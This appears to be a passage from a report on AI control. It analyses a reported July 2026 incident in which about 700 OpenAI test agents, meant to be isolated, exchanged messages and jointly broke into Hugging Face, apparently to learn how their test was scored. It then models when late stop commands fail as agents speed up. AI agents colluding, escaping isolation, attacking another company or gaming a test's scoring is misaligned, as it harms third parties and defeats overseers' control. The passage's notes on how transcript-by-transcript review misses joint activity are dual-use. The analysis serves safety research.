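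The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers these estimates very weak evidence. But even if staff were only four times as productive, a company that improves its models about twice as fast would be turning only part of that gain into faster progress. This would count against models of the feedback loop in which progress speeds up in proportion to research labour.

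### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of their cyber abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI established that its own agents had probably carried it out.

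The incident most directly contradicts the assumption that the agents act independently. Any estimate that treated the 1,200 agents as separate risks would have left out the possibility that hundreds would act together. Reviewers who read one agent's transcript at a time could also miss the joint activity, since each transcript might contain only a small part of it.

It also contradicts the assumption that controls work as designed. An STPA control diagram would have shown no channel between the agents, because the designers had not intended one. An analyst could still have found the problem by asking how each agent's isolation might fail, but only if the diagram listed isolation as something people had to enforce and check.

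The delay matters even more for models of a late stop command, which assume that somebody learns of the problem while it is still happening. The attack was over before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, so faster decisions after an alert would not have helped. Under the definition by Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI lost control if the attack amounted to serious harm, because people could not halt it in time. The attack also harmed another company, whereas their analysis covers only the developer's own system.

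The incident provides less support for the assumption that agents scheme. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. An agent that breaks rules to understand its score is misaligned in the sense that its developers did not intend the behaviour, but it doesn't need a hidden long-term goal. Nothing in the incident shows that such behaviour passes to a successor. FRAM assumes that nobody is working against the controls, so it would be a poor fit for the attack itself, though it could help explain how the isolation became inadequate.

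No STAMP-based analysis of the attack appears to exist. OpenAI and METR have both published reports, so an independent team could start one using CAST, the STAMP-based method for analysing past accidents. The analysis could establish who was responsible for keeping the agents isolated, what information those responsible received, and why they did not act on it.

### Turning a late stop command into a simulation

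Combining a hazard analysis with a growth model requires a number for each part of the delay. Pistillo and colleagues report that in the DNS incident the alert took up to 15 minutes, the review started three minutes later, and the stop came two and a half hours after that, for a total of about 2.8 hours.

One case can't show how much delays vary, so this example assumes that half of all delays are shorter than 2.8 hours and that about two thirds lie between half and twice that figure. It also assumes that an agent that leaves its limits needs 12 hours to cause serious harm at today's speed, and six hours if it works twice as fast. A modeller can then draw many delays at random and count how often the stop comes too late.

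| Agents' speed | Time until serious harm | Chance that the stop comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 12 hours | 2% |
| Twice today's | 6 hours | 14% |
| Four times | 3 hours | 46% |
| Eight times | 1.5 hours | 82% |

Some delays are much longer than usual, so the chance of a late stop rises sevenfold with the first doubling of agents' speed. If the laboratory accepts a late stop in at most one case in ten, the safeguard fails at about 1.8 times today's speed. A calculation with only the typical delay would put that failure at 4.3 times today's speed.

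A growth model can estimate when the safeguard will fail. If agents' speed doubles every year, the safeguard fails after about ten months, but if their speed doubles every four months, it fails after just over three.

The simulation can also compare remedies. With speed doubling every year, instant alerts would extend the safeguard's life from ten months to about 11. If staff took 30 minutes instead of two and a half hours to stop a run, the safeguard would last more than two and a half years. In this example, the laboratory should speed up the stop decision first.

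A sensitivity analysis shows which assumptions to examine next. If an agent inside a laboratory needs 48 hours instead of 12 to cause serious harm, the safeguard lasts two years longer. This parameter uncertainty is large because nobody has good data on how quickly an agent could cause such harm. There is also structural uncertainty, because faster agents may set off more alerts and slow reviewers down. If the review delay grows in proportion to the agents' speed, the safeguard fails after five months instead of ten.

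The weakest connection is between research progress and the speed of harm. A more capable agent might not act any faster, or it might cause harm much sooner because it makes fewer mistakes. Laboratories could measure this by having successive models carry out the same simulated attack in a sealed environment and recording how long each one takes.

Nobody appears to have published such a combined simulation for automated AI research. The arithmetic is simple, and a laboratory with a year of incident records could probably build a first version in a few weeks. It would need to include alerts that never come as well as late ones, and it should treat urgent alerts and routine reviews separately. At Anthropic, people almost always review a flagged transcript within a week, according to Pistillo and colleagues. If such a review typically took two days, the stop in this example would come too late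 98% of the time, even at today's speed.
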